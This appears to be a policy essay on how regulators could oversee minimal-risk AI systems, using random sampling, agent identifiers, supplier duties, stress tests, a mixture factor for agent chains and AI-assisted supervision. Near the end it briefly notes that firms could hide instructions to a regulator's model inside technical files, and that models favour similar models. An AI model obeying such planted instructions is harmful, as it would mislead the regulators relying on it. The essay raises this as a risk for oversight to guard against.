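The percentage depends almost entirely on the number of checks, so 100 clean checks would also give a limit of about 3% in a group of a million. This assumes that inspectors recognise every harmful system they examine. If they recognise only half, the limit rises to about 6%, or 600 systems in a group of 10,000.

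Even so, checking 100 systems could remove much of the uncertainty about self-rating. If 1% of the imaginary country's 17,000 systems rated as having no duties were misrated, the sample would contain about one of them. At 5% it would contain about five, and at 20% about 20. If the inspectors found five, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%, or roughly 300 to 1,900 systems. That range is wide, but far better than a guess from before 2021.

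Full inspections of all 100 systems would take the country's 20 inspectors the entire year. A two-day check of what each product does and how its maker rated it would take 200 days in total, as long as ten full inspections. The regulator could also select systems at random, weighted by their number of users, so that a recommendation engine with 30 million users would be far more likely to be selected than a parish council's chatbot.

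Finding the systems is harder, because nobody has a list of minimal-risk products. Officials could instead pick companies at random and ask what AI they sell or use, though they would miss foreign suppliers. The EU's general market surveillance law lets authorities check products by sampling. But under the AI Act, authorities need sufficient reason to suspect an error before they can re-examine a system that its provider exempted, and it is unclear whether random selection would be enough.

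An error rate also needs interpreting, because the group with the lower rate can still contain most of the errors. Hampton complained that in 2002–03 British officials checked 370,000 alcohol measures, of which 2% were inaccurate, but only 18,600 traders' weights, of which 6% were. The mix he preferred would have saved a quarter of a million inspections, but at the same error rates it would have found about 3,900 inaccurate items instead of 8,500. Hampton had a reason to accept that, since most faulty alcohol measures favour the customer.

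Organisations can also use random samples to check software that selects people for investigation. *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), recommends them for uses such as fraud detection. Suppose a benefits office investigates the 900 claims that its software scored highest and 100 that it drew at random. If it finds fraud in 10% of the first group and 3% of the second, the software is helping to find fraud. If it finds 10% in both, the software is no better than random selection. The random cases also help the office look for discrimination and find kinds of fraud that the software misses. The main objection is that innocent people face an investigation by chance, so the checks should be few and light. The report discusses the selection of people, but a regulator needs to test its own risk scores in the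 same way.

### Tools aimed at combined risk

Random checks of single systems would reveal little about harm that arises when systems interact or fail together. Regulators have other tools for that, mostly borrowed from finance, food safety and environmental law.

| Tool | Main cost | Legal power it needs in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for agents | Software changes by every provider, and staff to run the register | A new law, since the AI Act's database covers only listed high-risk uses |
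| Duties on model suppliers | Testing and record-keeping by the suppliers | Partly in place under the AI Act and financial law |
| Thresholds on total use | Counting users across many products | Partly in place, since the Commission can designate a model because of its reach |
| System-wide stress tests | Months of work by officials and dozens of firms | None if firms volunteer, otherwise a power to demand data |
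| A mixture factor | Stricter limits for every product, including harmless ones | A new law or tighter technical standards |
| AI-assisted supervision | Software, and staff to check what it flags | Access to firms' data, and safeguards for those it selects |

### Knowing which agent did what

An agent identifier is a code that stays with an AI agent so that a bank or an investigator can find out who runs it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes such codes, mainly for agents that make payments or contact people. If the four agents that wrote the investor's report had carried these codes, Agent A's log would show which search agent it used in March and which one had replaced it by April.

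Financial regulators already require codes that identify companies and trading algorithms. When the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, its trading partners struggled to work out which of its many companies owed them money. Governments then backed a worldwide system of identification codes for companies, and since 2018 EU investment firms have had to obtain a corporate client's code before trading for it. EU rules also require trading firms to mark each order with a code for the algorithm that produced it. The US standards agency NIST began work on identity standards for AI agents in early 2026.

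One objection is that a criminal's agent would carry a false code or none. Banks and large websites could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, as EU brokers do with companies that have no code. That would still miss agents that never need a bank. A central register could also let officials or hackers track what people do through their agents.

Voluntary registers tend to stay incomplete. The Dutch one covered 5% of public bodies' AI systems. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wants to make registration compulsory for government bodies and suggests discussing it for semi-public organisations in areas such as healthcare, education and public housing. A register of every minimal-risk product would cost far more and mostly list products such as spam filters.

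Food law uses a method that takes less staff time. Since 2005, EU food businesses have had to know who supplied them and which businesses they supplied, so officials can trace a contaminated ingredient without keeping a central list. If AI firms kept the same records, an official who found a fault in one transcription service could trace it to the underlying model, then to every other clinic that relied on that model. Officials could not trace a free model to firms that had downloaded it anonymously.

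### Duties on suppliers

A duty on a model's supplier can protect the users of thousands of products that no inspector will examine. The AI Act already makes developers document how they trained and tested a general-purpose model and pass information to the firms that build on it. Reed and colleagues warn that such duties can become box-ticking, because an official can confirm that a test took place without judging whether it was any good. They also argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough, and that technical limits should prevent it from acting outside its expected range. For example, a supplier could build in a spending limit that a customer's staff cannot switch off by accident.

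In November 2025, EU financial regulators designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Officials can now question and inspect these suppliers directly, instead of asking each bank about them, and the suppliers pay for their own oversight. Britain gave its Treasury a similar power in 2023 but had not designated any company by January 2026.

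Supplier duties could make correlated failure worse. Large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so heavy duties may leave customers with fewer suppliers. Regulators could limit this by scaling the duties to the number of products that depend on a model.

### Thresholds on total use

A regulator could base thresholds on the total number of people affected by a shared source of risk, rather than on the number of users of one product. If a large service then split into many small apps to avoid the heaviest duties, the supplier of the model they share would have extra duties instead.

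The AI Act has the beginnings of such a rule, because reach is one of the criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. But the supplier may not know how many people use those businesses' products, and people can run a downloaded model on a private computer without registering.

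American water law sets total limits on pollution. For a polluted river, a state calculates the most phosphorus, for example, that the river can take in a day, subtracts a margin of safety and divides the rest among the sources. If the limit is 100 kg, the margin 10 kg and the farms' share 50 kg, factories and sewage works get 40 kg between them. Officials can write a factory's share into its permit, but they have much less power over runoff from farms. Total limits on AI would probably also work well for a few large suppliers and poorly for thousands of small users of free models.

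### Stress tests for a whole system

In a stress test, a regulator describes a crisis and checks whether firms could survive it. A system-wide test also checks whether their plans work when they all act at once. The Bank of England ran one with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms, and published the results in November 2024, nearly a year and a half after it began. Some funds planned to borrow from banks in a crisis, but the banks were willing to lend less than the funds expected. Testing one firm at a time would not have revealed this mismatch.

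A health regulator could test AI transcription in the same way. Suppose 40 hospitals use one service, and each plans to switch to the same rival if the service fails. Each plan looks sound on its own, but if the rival can take on only ten new hospitals at short notice, a failure would leave 30 without a service. A questionnaire and a few meetings would reveal this shortfall and cost far less than inspecting the software in each hospital.

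In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised Britain's financial regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests by the end of the year. In early December there seemed to be no published results from such a test. The Financial Conduct Authority runs a scheme to help firms try out AI products, but the scheme examines one firm's product at a time.

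The main objection is that a test covers only the crisis its designers imagined, as the investment banks' tests of mortgage securities before 2007 showed. An agent built on a language model may also act differently from how its owner describes it in a questionnaire. Testers could let copies of the firms' real agents trade in a simulated market, but firms would be reluctant to hand them over.

### The mixture factor

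Chemical regulators also have to deal with many small exposures that each look safe. If they know what is in a mixture, they can add the exposures together as shares of their limits:

combined exposure = (exposure 1 ÷ limit 1) + (exposure 2 ÷ limit 2) + …

OSHA's rules on workplace air divide a worker's exposure to each substance by its limit and add the results. The total should not exceed 1. A worker who breathes three solvents at half their limits has a total of 1.5, which is too high even though each solvent is within its limit.

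If nobody knows which chemicals people will be exposed to together, a regulator can divide every limit by a fixed number, called a mixture assessment factor. With a factor of 5, exposure to each chemical can reach at most a fifth of its old limit, so any five together stay within the combined limit, though ten could still reach twice that. The European Commission has been considering such a factor for REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, since 2020, but had not put one into law by late 2025. Chemical companies object that it would tighten limits on many substances that do no harm in combination.

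The closest match in AI is a chain of agents. If a regulator would accept a 5% failure rate from an agent working alone and wants a 50-step chain to fail no more often, it has to divide the limit by 50, so that each step fails at most 0.1% of the time. The right factor depends on the length of the chain, which the maker of one agent may not know. A maker whose agent always works alone would have to make it more reliable than necessary. The AI Act also sets few numerical limits that a regulator could divide. A factor wouldn't help with pricing programs that raise prices together, because none of them fails.

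### Supervising with AI

Regulators can use AI to search many more systems or documents than their staff could. In *Machine learning for environmental monitoring* (2018), Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks predicted which American facilities would fail a water pollution inspection. Sending inspectors to the facilities with the worst predictions could have detected about seven times as many violations. The number only doubled when the researchers kept some chance of inspection for every facility and respected each state's budget, but this plan is more realistic because a facility that knows it will never be inspected has less reason to comply.

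Chicago began using a model's forecasts to schedule restaurant inspections in 2015, after a trial suggested that inspectors would find critical violations about a week sooner. But Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho showed in 2019 that using online reviews to choose restaurants for inspection could unfairly target Asian restaurants, because the reviews reflect customers' prejudices. A regulator that chose which AI products to examine by counting complaints could make a similar mistake.

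False alarms would take up much of the time that the software saved. Suppose the imaginary country uses an AI tool to read the public descriptions of its 17,000 systems without duties, of which 850 are misrated. The tool catches 80% of the misrated systems and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 680 misrated systems and 1,615 correctly rated ones, so about 30% of its flags would be right. If each flag took one day to check, checking them all would take 2,295 days, which is more than the authority's budget for inspections.

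The authority could instead check 200 of the flagged systems, chosen at random, and expect to find about 60 misrated ones. If it chose 200 at random from all 17,000, it would expect to find about ten. But the tool would miss 170 misrated systems, which might all be of one type that it does not recognise, and the authority could discover this only by checking systems the tool had not flagged.

A language model that reads companies' documents can also make mistakes that an experienced official would not. A firm could hide instructions to the model in its technical file, and a model that assesses other models tends to favour those that resemble it. Staff may stop questioning the model's conclusions after it has been right for a few months. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that predictions from a "black box" raise concerns about transparency and fairness. A firm that objects to an inspection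 should at least be able to learn what kind of information led to it.

The authority could do this with its existing staff. If it spent 200 of its 2,000 inspection days a year following up the tool's flags and another 200 on two-day random checks of the low-risk tier, it would have 1,600 days left, enough for 80 full inspections instead of 100.
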